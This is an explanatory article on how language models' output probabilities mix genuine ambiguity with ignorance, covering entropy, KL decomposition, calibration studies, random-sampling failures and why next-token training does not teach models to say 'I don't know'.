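# Ambiguity and ignorance in language model outputs, and why next-token training does not teach "I don't know"

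## What are the two kinds of uncertainty, and what does a language model output?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, and it learns to predict, at each point, which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that have had further training.

Such predictions are often uncertain, and for more than one reason. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, show the difference with two prompts about a lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in ..." has, near enough, one right continuation: "Sweden". "Vänern is ..." has many, since a writer might go on with "a", "located", "deep" or "popular". A model that divides its probability between Sweden and Norway after the first prompt lacks a fact about geography. A model that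 divides its probability among a dozen words after the second may lack nothing, because writers really do go on in different ways. (The first prompt has one right answer only "near enough" because Vänern is also the largest lake in the European Union. In a later post about the work, Ahdritz and colleagues also use the wording "in the country of", which leaves Sweden alone.)

Aleatoric uncertainty is spread in the true distribution of answers, which more knowledge would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty is the gap between the model's distribution and the true one, which more knowledge would close. A distribution is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and the probabilities sum to one. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) traces "aleatoric" to the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice,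 and "epistemic" to the Greek *episteme*, knowledge.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, have a neat pair of examples. Before a coin toss, the best possible model can offer only fifty-fifty. Now ask someone who speaks no Swahili whether "kichwa" means head or tail. That person may also answer fifty-fifty, over the same two outcomes, but a dictionary ends the matter at once. (It means head.)

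The distinction is older than language models. Risk analysts needed it for questions such as whether a nuclear waste site will stay sealed. *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment* describes how analysts of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in New Mexico, separated the disruptions that might strike the site over a regulatory period of 10,000 years from their own uncertainty about many of the inputs to their calculations. Hüllermeier and Waegeman credit the terms "aleatory" and "epistemic" to Hora (1996) and Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009). The 2009 paper, *Aleatory or epistemic?*, gives engineers a pragmatic test. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. The answer depends on who is doing the modelling, and researchers still dispute how firm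 the line is.

In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty usually occur together. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind load on a building. The wind varies at random, but engineers use past records to estimate how it varies, and a short record gives a poor estimate.

Machine learning researchers adopted the terms later. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point to work on medical decisions by Senge and colleagues in 2014 and on deep learning by Kendall and Gal in 2017. They also borrow an example from Kull and Flach about two rain forecasts. A forecaster may have solid grounds for a figure of 50%, but may offer 20% on another occasion only as a rough estimate from scant data. The 50% reflects how variable the weather is, while the 20% might change a lot with one more year of records.

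In language, aleatoric uncertainty mostly takes the form of several valid answers. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) contrasts the question "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?", whose only answer is insulin, with "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?", which has several answers, including metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors, some more likely than others. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman et al., 2025) illustrates epistemic uncertainty with a model that was trained mainly on English and then has to work in a language with few written resources. Training on more text in that language would reduce this uncertainty.

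A question can also have several answers because its wording leaves open which one the asker wants. "Who won the 2023 World Cup?" is underspecified because the answer is Spain in women's football, South Africa in men's rugby and Australia in men's cricket. Once the asker names the sport, one answer remains. In AmbigQA, a collection of questions that Min and colleagues built in 2020, each ambiguous question comes with reworded versions that each match one reading and have their own answer, according to *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026). By contrast, "Name one component of the fire triangle" has three correct answers (heat, fuel and oxygen) but only one meaning, so the asker has nothing to clarify.

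Researchers disagree about how to classify underspecified questions. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) counts their uncertainty as aleatoric because a better model would not remove it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that a clarification from the user does remove it, which makes it hard to call the uncertainty irreducible. Tomov and colleagues exclude underspecified questions and study only those that would still have several answers after any clarification. Because underspecification has a different remedy, it is safest to treat it as a separate case.

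### From scores to text

A language model works with tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, or a punctuation mark. Its vocabulary is fixed and typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given some text, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are called scores, or logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative.

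A function named the softmax then turns scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every number positive, and divides each result by the total, which makes them sum to one:

probability of token i = exp(score of i) / sum of exp(score of j) over all tokens j

Suppose that after "Vänern is the largest lake in" only three tokens have scores large enough to matter: 2.0 for "Sweden", 2.0 for "Norway" and 1.3 for "Europe". The exponentials of these scores are about 7.4, 7.4 and 3.7. Dividing each by their total, 18.5, gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, which sums to one however little the model has learned about lakes. (Ahdritz and colleagues use these three probabilities as an illustration in their post; the scores are one set that would produce them.)

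To produce text, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, or sometimes takes the most likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Kang and colleagues stress that every step produces a new distribution, so a long answer comes from hundreds of them. In the lake example, the software would write "Sweden" in about four runs out of ten, "Norway" in four and "Europe" in two. A reader who sees the sentence "Vänern is the largest lake in Norway" can't tell from it that the model gave "Norway" a probability of 0.40.

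A language model can word the same answer in several ways. It can give the capital of France as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and each wording has its own probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. To get a single probability for an answer, Tomov and colleagues group wordings by meaning and add up the probabilities in each group. The definitions that follow apply both to distributions over next tokens and to distributions over these groups.

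### Entropy, cross-entropy loss and calibration

Entropy is a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For a distribution p it is

H(p) = − sum of p(i) × log p(i) over all outcomes i

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If all the probability lies on one outcome, the entropy is zero. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, the earlier lake distribution has 1.05, and a fair die has 1.79. High entropy can be correct. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney and Wails study prompts about chance events, where a model's token probabilities should match the real odds. For the roll of a fair die, the ideal output has an entropy of 1.79 nats, and a model that put nearly all the probability on "4" would be wrong because its entropy was too low.

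The cross-entropy loss for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the next token is "Sweden" and the model gave it a probability of 0.40, the loss is 0.92. The loss would be 0.11 at a probability of 0.90 and 4.6 at 0.01, so it rises steeply as the probability approaches zero. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, adjusts the model to minimize the average loss over the whole training text.

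Probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that things given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, report strong evidence that base models, meaning models after pretraining and before any further training, are typically calibrated on next tokens. They explain this by the fact that a miscalibrated model could lower its loss with a simple adjustment to its probabilities. Suppose a model gives 70% to its preferred answer on a large set of yes-or-no questions and is right on only 60% of them. Its average loss on that set is 0.696, and lowering the 70 to 60 would reduce the loss to 0.673. A model is calibrated when no such adjustment helps, and Nakkiran and colleagues prove a precise version of this equivalence. They also assume, plausibly, that pretraining finds these easy improvements.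 Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, provide some support for this. They recalibrated 45 publicly available models after training and reduced the loss on fresh text by less than 0.34%, so the models had little miscalibration to remove.

A model can be perfectly calibrated without being able to assess its own knowledge. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a model that ignores the context and always predicts each token at its overall frequency in the language. If "Sweden" makes up one token in 100,000, this model gives it a probability of 0.001% after "Vänern is the largest lake in" and after every other text. That figure is exactly right over the language as a whole, so the model is perfectly calibrated. It is also useless, because the context contains nearly all the available information about the next token.

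### Splitting the loss in two

The missing piece is a way to say how much of a model's loss comes from the world and how much from the model. Write p* for the true distribution of answers and p for the model's. The expected loss is the cross-entropy of the two, − sum of p*(i) × log p(i), and it splits exactly:

cross-entropy(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* || p)

Tomov and colleagues label the left side total uncertainty, the first term on the right aleatoric and the second epistemic. The first term is the entropy of the truth. The model does not appear in it, so no improvement to the model can lower it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

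KL(p* || p) = sum of p*(i) × log( p*(i) / p(i) )

The KL divergence is the average extra loss from using the model's probabilities, p, in place of the true ones, p*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. It grows very large when the model gives a tiny probability to something that happens often. The split of the expected loss into two terms follows from −log p(i) = −log p*(i) + log(p*(i)/p(i)). Averaging both parts over the true distribution gives its entropy plus the KL divergence.

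The three worked cases below are in nats. For the second and third, Tomov and colleagues estimated the true distributions by counting how often the relevant facts occur together in data. The model's distributions in those two cases are made up.

| Question | True distribution p* | Model's distribution p | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In which country is Vänern the largest lake? | Sweden 1 | Sweden 0.40, Norway 0.40, Europe 0.20 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
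| Name one component of the fire triangle | Fuel 0.36, heat 0.35, oxygen 0.29 | The same | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0 |
| Name one princess in *Frozen* | Elsa 0.67, Anna 0.33 | Elsa 0.95, Anna 0.05 | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

Ignorance accounts for all of the loss on the lake question, none of it on the fire triangle question, and more than a third of it on the *Frozen* question. The model looks confident about *Frozen*, since its own distribution has an entropy of only 0.20, but its proportions are off, and that error produces the epistemic part of the loss. The error may not matter to a user, because the 0.67 comes from 188 counts for Elsa against 91 for Anna, and Anna is just as correct an answer. A model can therefore be wrong about p* without giving a wrong answer, although the two errors nearly coincide on questions with a single answer.

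The formula is also hard to apply in practice because p* is unknown outside such specially built datasets. For ordinary text, Ahdritz and colleagues use a much larger model as a stand-in for p*, which is reasonable but imperfect, since the larger model lacks some knowledge too. Calling the second term "reducible" also assumes, as Tomov and colleagues acknowledge, that a model of the kind in question could represent the true distribution.

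The same equation describes the training loss when averaged over all the contexts in a body of text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split this loss into an irreducible part, which belongs to the language, and a reducible part, which is zero only if the model's probabilities are exactly right. They also report that for calibrated models, the average entropy of the predictions equals the total loss. Entropy, which anyone can compute from the output alone, thus tracks the sum of the two parts, and a single distribution does not show how much each contributes.

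Kang and colleagues give a version of this split for scores that don't use logarithms. They call the part that even a perfect predictor would suffer Bayes risk, and the rest excess risk. For instance, suppose we score the *Frozen* question by whether a guess matches an answer drawn from p*. Always guessing "Elsa" fails 33% of the time, which is the lowest possible rate. Always guessing "Anna" fails 67% of the time, so its excess risk is 34 percentage points.

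### Why the difference matters

People who use predictions can often refuse to decide, put the decision off or find out more, and then it matters a good deal which kind of uncertainty they face. It may not matter to someone who has to bet at once and cannot learn anything more, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede to the Bayesian statisticians who argue that a single probability is enough.

Highlighting the words to which a model gave low probability is an unreliable way to warn users about hallucinations, the false statements that models produce in fluent and confident prose. Ahdritz and colleagues explain that a word can also have low probability because many others would fit. If a model incorrectly writes "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of Finland" and gave "Finland" 5%, the highlight is a useful warning. If it writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes" and gave "lakes" 5%, the highlight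 isn't evidence of an error, because the other 95% may have gone to "landscapes", "cities" and "people", which would be just as valid.

The right response depends on the case. When the model lacks the knowledge, it should look the answer up or abstain, meaning decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". When the question is underspecified, it should ask what the user meant. When several answers are valid, it should give one or all of them. A model that confuses these cases may withhold an answer it has, as when it abstains on the fire triangle, or waste the user's time, as when it asks "Which Vänern do you mean?" but lacks only the name of the country.

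Nguyen-Hien and colleagues complain that most research on uncertainty in language models supports only one decision, whether to accept or reject an answer. They cite a robotics system by Park and colleagues as one of the few exceptions. When the language model that controls the robot is very uncertain about a request, the system checks whether the request is feasible. The robot asks the user for clarification if it is and abstains if it is not.

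## Why do ambiguity and ignorance give the same token probabilities?

Suppose a language model gives the answers John, Paul, George and Ringo a probability of 25% each. It might do this after "Name one of the Beatles", when all four answers are right, or after "Which of the Beatles was born first?", when only Ringo is right and the model has not learned the band's birthdays. In both cases, the model would write each name in about a quarter of its runs.

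The total loss is the same for both questions, but it is all aleatoric uncertainty for the naming question and all epistemic uncertainty for the birthday question. Assume, for simplicity, that people who name one of the Beatles choose each of them equally often. The true distribution is then 25% each, and its entropy, which is the aleatoric uncertainty, is log 4, or 1.39 nats. The model matches this distribution exactly, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0. For the birthday question, the true distribution puts all the probability on Ringo, so the aleatoric uncertainty is 0. The model gives Ringo only 25%, so the KL divergence, which is the epistemic uncertainty, is −log 0.25, or 1.39 nats.

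The total loss is the same when a question involves both ambiguity and ignorance. Suppose a model is asked to "Name a Beatle who was born in 1940" and gives 25% to each of the four Beatles. Its loss is 1.39 whichever name comes next. The question has two right answers, John and Ringo, and if people give them equally often, half of the expected loss (0.69) is aleatoric, from ambiguity, and the other half is epistemic, from ignorance. You could not tell how much came from ignorance by measuring the model's loss, even on thousands of such questions.

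### Why no formula can separate them

Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula based only on the predicted distribution can measure epistemic uncertainty, whether it uses entropy, the highest probability, or the gap between the top two answers. For any prediction p over K answers, where K is at least two, there is one possible true distribution for which the epistemic uncertainty of p is zero, and another for which it is at least log K.

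To prove this, first let the true distribution be p itself, so the KL divergence is zero. Next, let the true distribution put all its probability on the answer that is least likely under p. The KL divergence is then −log of that answer's probability under p. Since the K probabilities sum to one, the lowest is at most 1/K, so the divergence is at least log K.

A formula whose only input is p must return the same value for both truths, so it cannot measure epistemic uncertainty correctly for both.

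The model gave Sweden, Norway and Europe probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, so its epistemic uncertainty could be anything from 0 to 1.61 nats. The top of this range is −log 0.20, and for any three answers it is at least log 3, or 1.10. Confident predictions leave a wider range. If a model gives 97% to one answer and 1% to each of three others, its epistemic uncertainty could be as high as 4.61. Among distributions over four answers, the uniform one has the narrowest range, from 0 to 1.39.

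The proposition is about what is possible, and it does not make the two truths equally likely. The question "Which of the Beatles was born first?" clearly has one answer, so a probability of 25% on each name shows ignorance. But we know there is one answer from the question, not from the probabilities.

### Calibration and the two kinds of coin

Even a calibrated model, whose probabilities match what happens, can give the same probabilities under ambiguity and ignorance. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with coins. A predictor may give heads 50% because it has learned that a coin is fair, or because it cannot distinguish between two coins with opposite biases.

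Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of coins that land heads 90% of the time and coins that land heads 10% of the time, and the predictor cannot tell which is which. It gives heads a 50% probability on every toss. This is perfectly calibrated, because over many coins half the tosses come up heads, but it is 40 percentage points away from each coin's true probability of heads.

Johnson and colleagues' definition of calibration makes this explicit. A predictor sorts its inputs into groups and treats all the inputs in a group alike. It is calibrated if

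prediction for input x = average true probability over all inputs in the same group as x

A predictor can ignore something important about its inputs, such as which way a coin is biased, and still be calibrated if its probabilities match the average outcome in each group of inputs it treats alike. The extra error from grouping different inputs together is called the grouping loss. A model that predicts every token at its overall frequency in the language is an extreme case, because it puts every text into a single group.

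*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) gives a visual example. One set of pictures contains only Rubin figures, the drawings that look like either a vase or two faces, and each is truly a 50:50 case. Another set mixes clear vases with clear faces that the classifier has not yet learned to tell apart. A calibrated classifier assigns "vase" a probability of 50% for every picture in both sets.

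They divide the uncertainty with the law of total variance. Write f for the true probability of heads (or "vase") for one input, and m for its average over the group. Then

m(1 − m) = average of f(1 − f) + variance of f

The left side is the total uncertainty, the average on the right is the aleatoric part, and the variance of f is the epistemic part. For the bag of biased coins, f(1 − f) is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for every coin, and f always lies 0.4 from its average, so its variance is 0.4² = 0.16.

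| Inputs in the group | Prediction | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coins, or Rubin figures | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half 90% coins, half 10% coins | 50% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Half clear vases, half clear faces | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Calibration limits a model's average ignorance. On any group of inputs, a calibrated model's average loss equals its average entropy, and ignorance contributes at most that much. When the model gives 97% to one answer and 1% to each of three others, the entropy is 0.17 nats, so its average ignorance over such cases is at most 0.17 nats. When it gives 25% to each of four answers, its average ignorance can be anywhere from zero to 1.39 nats. Low entropy in a calibrated model therefore means low average ignorance, but high entropy can come from ambiguity or ignorance.

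Even this ceiling is less secure when a model writes at length. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared the entropy of models' predictions during generation with the models' loss on human text. In base models, entropy rose above the loss as the text grew longer. Their preferred explanation is that small errors accumulate because each generated token becomes part of the context for the next. On ordinary prose, the drift was about as bad in models with around 70 billion parameters as in much smaller ones.

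### Confident outputs

So far we have mostly discussed flat distributions, which spread probability over several answers. Peaked distributions, which put nearly all of it on one answer, are also hard to interpret. Either kind can be warranted or unwarranted, which gives four cases. The table has two rows for the unwarranted peak, because a model can be confidently wrong about a fact or can concentrate on one answer when it should choose at random. In the peaked rows, the other three names get 1% each. Uncertainties are in nats.

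| Case | Question | Model's output | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, warranted | Name one of the Beatles | 25% on each name | 1.39 | 0 |
| Flat, unwarranted | Which Beatle was born first? | 25% on each name | 0 | 1.39 |
| Peaked, warranted | Which Beatle was born first? | 97% on Ringo | 0 | 0.03 |
| Peaked, unwarranted: confident error | Which Beatle was born first? | 97% on John | 0 | 4.61 |
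| Peaked, unwarranted: should be random | Pick a Beatle at random | 97% on Paul | 1.39 | 2.08 |

All three peaked outputs have the same entropy, 0.17, although their epistemic uncertainty ranges from almost nothing to 4.61.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, make the same distinction between the two kinds of unwarranted peak. They call it semantic miscalibration when a model confidently states that "strawberry" contains two Rs (it has three), and probabilistic miscalibration when a model that should pick a random number between 1 and 10 picks 7 more than 60% of the time. Any single 7 is a valid answer, so the second fault appears only over many requests.

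### Tests with known odds

Unwarranted peaks are easiest to detect when the prompt determines the correct probabilities. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) tested models on problems about drawing marbles from a bag, lightning striking one tree in a grove, and sampling a number from an interval. In one example, a bag holds 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. The probability of drawing red should be about 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

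All twelve models tested did poorly. On the marbles and the trees, the chat models did worse than a crude rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous option. Irrelevant details also affected the probabilities. For instance, GPT-4o mini often chose whichever option the prompt mentioned first.

Newer models had the same fault. Toney-Wails and Wails measured the token probabilities of GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model on ten chance events. When the prompt asked for the flip of a fair coin, GPT-4.1 gave "Heads" a probability of 99.9% and DeepSeek gave it 99.8%. For a fair die, GPT-4.1 gave "4" a probability of 92% instead of the correct 17%. The models always answered with a possible outcome, so checking only whether answers were valid would not have revealed the error.

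*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can do harm. The researchers asked Google's Gemini models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability so that an attacker cannot predict the choice. An attacker facing a truly random patrol would succeed 75% of the time. An attacker who had watched a model and then attacked the server it inspected least would succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash, and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

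In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction did affect the output. GPT-4o correctly gave 70% and 30% when asked to describe the distribution, so ignorance of probability does not explain its failure to sample from it.

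Changing how the software draws tokens did not fix this. The usual control is temperature. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying the softmax, so a high temperature shrinks the differences between scores and flattens the distribution. On some of Jang and colleagues' prompts, the top two scores were 14 apart, which made the leading token about 1.2 million times as likely as the next. Turning that gap into a 70/30 split would take a temperature near 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

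These results expose a weakness in the definitions. Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to be the part that more knowledge would remove, but the KL divergence counts the whole gap between a model's probabilities and the right ones as epistemic. If a model can state the odds of a fair coin and still gives "Heads" 99.9%, more facts about coins would not close that gap. The right probabilities are also open to dispute. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they test a normative assumption, that a model's probabilities should match the odds in the text. A developer might argue that an assistant only has to give a suitable answer, such as "Heads", but that argument fails for the security patrol, where the user explicitly needs a random choice.

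Much of the peaking comes from post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Gu and colleagues asked models for a random digit and read the probabilities of the first token. The base version of Qwen3-8B gave each digit between 5% and 14%, not far from the correct 10%, while the post-trained version put 66% on a single digit. Jang and colleagues tracked OLMo-2 through training and measured how much of its probability would have to move to match the target. The share rose from 24% in the base model to 44% after three later stages, increasing at each one. Base models are not reliable either, since all three in Jang and colleagues' main comparison failed on targets with five options of unequal probability. Cao and colleagues found that post-training also lowered entropy on ordinary text while raising the loss.

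Training can also widen the distributions again. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models on requests for random numbers from stated distributions, then tested them on requests such as naming a random city. Before this training, Gemma-3-27B concentrated 90% of its first-token probability on an average of 2.3 tokens. Afterwards, it spread the same 90% over 63 tokens. However, arithmetic scores fell substantially across the models, and spreading probability over more cities does not make a model any better at signalling which facts it lacks.

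### When entropy does track ignorance

Entropy is a good guide to ignorance if every question has exactly one right answer. Aleatoric uncertainty is then zero, and epistemic uncertainty is −log of the probability the model gave to the right answer. Tomov and colleagues prove two theorems about this case, one for high entropy and one for low entropy.

The theorem for high entropy gives a guarantee. If a distribution is spread out, no answer in it can have a very high probability, and that includes the right one. Suppose there are four possible answers and the entropy is at least 1 nat. To find the highest probability that any answer could have, give one answer a probability of α and divide the rest equally among the other three, which makes the entropy as large as possible for that α:

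−α log α − (1 − α) log((1 − α)/3) = 1

The solution is α ≈ 0.67. The right answer therefore has a probability of at most 0.67, and the epistemic uncertainty is at least −log 0.67, or 0.40 nats. This lower bound weakens as the number of possible answers grows. With a hundred answers, one of them could have a probability of 0.87 at the same entropy, so the bound falls to 0.14 nats.

The theorem limits how often low-entropy answers can be wrong, but it cannot guarantee that any single one is right. Suppose a model's average loss is 0.20 nats, and on 80% of questions its entropy is at most 0.325 nats, which means that its top answer has a probability of at least 90%. Whenever that top answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 10%, and the loss is at least 2.30 nats. With an average loss of 0.20, such errors can occur on at most 8.7% of all questions, since 0.20/2.30 = 0.087.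 At least 89% of the model's confident answers must therefore be right.

Both arguments fail once questions can have several right answers. A model that matches the truth may then need high entropy, and low entropy may be a mistake. If every question had four equally good answers, the relationship would reverse, and low entropy would show that the model was wrong. Tomov and colleagues use this point to show that the obstacle is not knowing in advance how much ambiguity a question has, rather than ambiguity alone. They also note that researchers have mostly tested uncertainty measures on questions with one answer, where entropy works best. Their own experiments on questions with several answers gave much weaker results.

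### Different words for the same answer

Token probabilities also spread over different wordings of one answer, which reflects neither ignorance nor a choice between answers. If a model asked for the capital of France gives 50% to "Paris", 30% to "It" (for "It's Paris") and 20% to "The", the entropy of the next-token distribution is 1.03 nats, but the entropy over meanings is zero because all three openings lead to the same answer.

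Johnson and colleagues give an example in which all the sources of spread could contribute. Someone asks a model about digit 5641 of π, and the model gives a low probability to "That is 7". The model may not have learned the digit, or it may have learned it but spread probability over many other acceptable replies, such as "Sure, it's an odd number."

A high probability for one token can also hide uncertainty about the tokens that follow. Gu and colleagues point out that the actions "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token. A model could give "move" a probability of 99% and then give "left" and "right" equal probabilities.

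Grouping answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, removes the spread over wordings but not the spread over the Beatles, because John, Paul, George and Ringo are four different meanings. The proof applies to distributions over meanings as well as over tokens.

### One distribution from one query

The impossibility result applies to the distribution that a model gives for a single query. It still holds if we ask the same question a thousand times, because the answers are all draws from that distribution and only make the estimate of p more precise.

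Asking a model a different question can supply new information. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from American opinion surveys and had GPT-4o answer each one in the role of 100 different people. Compared with the real survey results, 46% of the probability was in the wrong place. When they asked the model directly how the public had answered, the error fell to 22%. The model had evidently learned more about the spread of opinion than its individual answers showed. But its description of that spread can also be wrong, and an error of 22% is not small.

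The proof does not cover other kinds of evidence either. Someone could compare several models, add a possible answer to the prompt and see how the probabilities change, or examine the internal numbers from which the model computes its scores. The proof shows that a method needs something besides p, but not that any of these methods works. It also assumes a fixed list of K answers, whereas a model that writes whole sentences can comment on its own answer. Its vocabulary includes the tokens that spell "I don't know", and how much probability it gives them depends on its training.

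## What does next-token training teach a model about saying "I don't know"?

Pretraining repeats one step an enormous number of times. The software takes a piece of text from the corpus, the writing that the developers train on, and the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software looks up which token came next in the text and calculates the loss. It then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model would give this token a slightly higher probability.

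In the lake example, the model gave 0.40 to "Sweden", 0.40 to "Norway" and 0.20 to "Europe". Suppose the corpus continues with "Sweden". With a softmax, the direction in which each score has to move to reduce the loss is

push on the score of token i = (1 if token i came next, 0 if it did not) − probability of token i

The score for "Sweden" gets a push of +0.60, "Norway" gets −0.40 and "Europe" gets −0.20. The software works backwards through the model to find weight changes that move the scores this way, then goes on to the next piece of text.

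Some token always comes next, so the model always has a target and cannot pass. The corpus also has no labels that explain why a prediction was poor. Suppose the model gives 25% to each of the four Beatles and "Ringo" comes next. The pushes are +0.75 for Ringo and −0.25 for each of the others, whether the question was "Name one of the Beatles" or "Which Beatle was born first?"

The two cases do lead to different results over many documents. If writers name each Beatle equally often, Ringo's score goes up by 0.75 a quarter of the time and down by 0.25 the rest of the time, which averages to zero, so the distribution stays flat. On the question of who was born first, every correct document raises Ringo's score. Training therefore removes ignorance wherever the corpus repeats a fact often enough, but it does so by changing the probabilities of the answers. It never rewards the model for signalling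 that it lacked the fact.

Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) surveyed the work on abstention in *Know Your Limits* and found no studies of it in pretraining. *I Don't Know* (2024) is an exception, since it adds a dedicated abstention token to the vocabulary.

### A birthday the model has not learned

Without such a token, "I don't know" is a string of text like any other. The model's loss is lowest when the probability it gives the phrase matches how often authors wrote it in that context.

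Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe a simple setting in which to see what follows. Each question has one right answer, picked at random, so that no pattern in other facts helps to work it out. Authors give the right answer with some fixed probability and otherwise write "I don't know". Suppose the questions are about birthdays, there are 365 possible dates, and authors give the date 99% of the time and write "I don't know" the other 1%. A model has learned this habit but not the birthday of the person in question. If it gives a probability of a to "I don't know" and divides the rest equally among the dates, its expected loss is

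loss = −0.99 × log((1 − a)/365) − 0.01 × log a

The minimum is at a = 0.01, which leaves 0.99/365, or 0.27%, for each date. The table compares this model with one that puts 90% on "I don't know" and with two that have learned the date. Losses are in nats.

| Has the model learned the date? | Probability of "I don't know" | Probability of the right date | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1% | 0.27% | 5.90 |
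| No | 90% | 0.027% | 8.12 |
| Yes | 1% | 99% | 0.06 |
| Yes | 90% | 10% | 2.28 |

When a model hasn't learned a date, outputting "I don't know" raises its loss by about 2.2 nats. Training therefore pushes it towards the behavior in the first row, where it writes a wrong date in 98.7% of runs.

The penalty is the same for the model that has learned the date, because the number of possible dates cancels out of the difference. It would still be 2.2 nats with ten possible answers or ten million. Learning the date lowers the model's best loss from 5.90 to 0.06 nats, but the best probability for "I don't know" stays at 1%. In this setting, how often the model writes "I don't know" does not show whether it has learned the answer.

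Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. DeepSeek-V3 has had post-training, so the calculation doesn't describe it exactly, but its behaviour is what we would expect from the first row.

The result depends on authors' habits being the same for every person, which isn't true of real text. Authors are more likely to admit ignorance about a medieval peasant's birthday than about Einstein's, and a model can learn that. Since models also tend not to learn obscure facts, a base model may say "I don't know" somewhat more often when it doesn't know the answer. This doesn't hold for facts that are rare in the corpus but known to the people who write about them. An obituary writer knows when the person was born, so a model that learns from obituaries learns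 to give a date.

### The author's ignorance and the model's

People also express doubt and certainty for reasons that have little to do with what they know. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) counted such phrases in posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer websites within a widely used pretraining corpus. "I'm sure" and "It must be" occurred 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers, while "It could be" and "Maybe it's" occurred 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers. People asking for help wrote things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", and people answering often wrote "I think" to be polite.

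On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 was right 42% of the time when Zhou and colleagues began its answer with "I'm certain it's" and 56% of the time when they began it with "I would need to double check but maybe it's". They tentatively suggest that the model imitates the people who use each phrase, since a hedge in the training text often comes just before a good answer.

A more direct test needs a model without post-training, because post-training may teach a model when to hedge. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on only Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early twentieth century. They measured the model's perplexity on 92 real historical events and 92 invented ones, such as a campaign by the general Li Jing against the Arab Empire. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss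 per token, so it is low for text that the model predicts well. It averaged 31 for the real events and 75 for the invented ones. When the model answered questions, its answers contained a phrase of doubt 8.3% of the time on familiar kinds of question and 3.5% of the time on unfamiliar ones, such as questions about modern inventions.

The model hedged more on questions about which it had more information. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a polite convention in the old texts, where an official says "this foolish minister does not know" and then gives a detailed answer. In the same tests, four English GPT-2 models hedged in roughly 4% of answers to both kinds of question. Three Japanese models, trained mostly on encyclopedia and web text, almost never hedged. The largest GPT-2 completed "The population of Mars is approximately" with "6.6 billion people".

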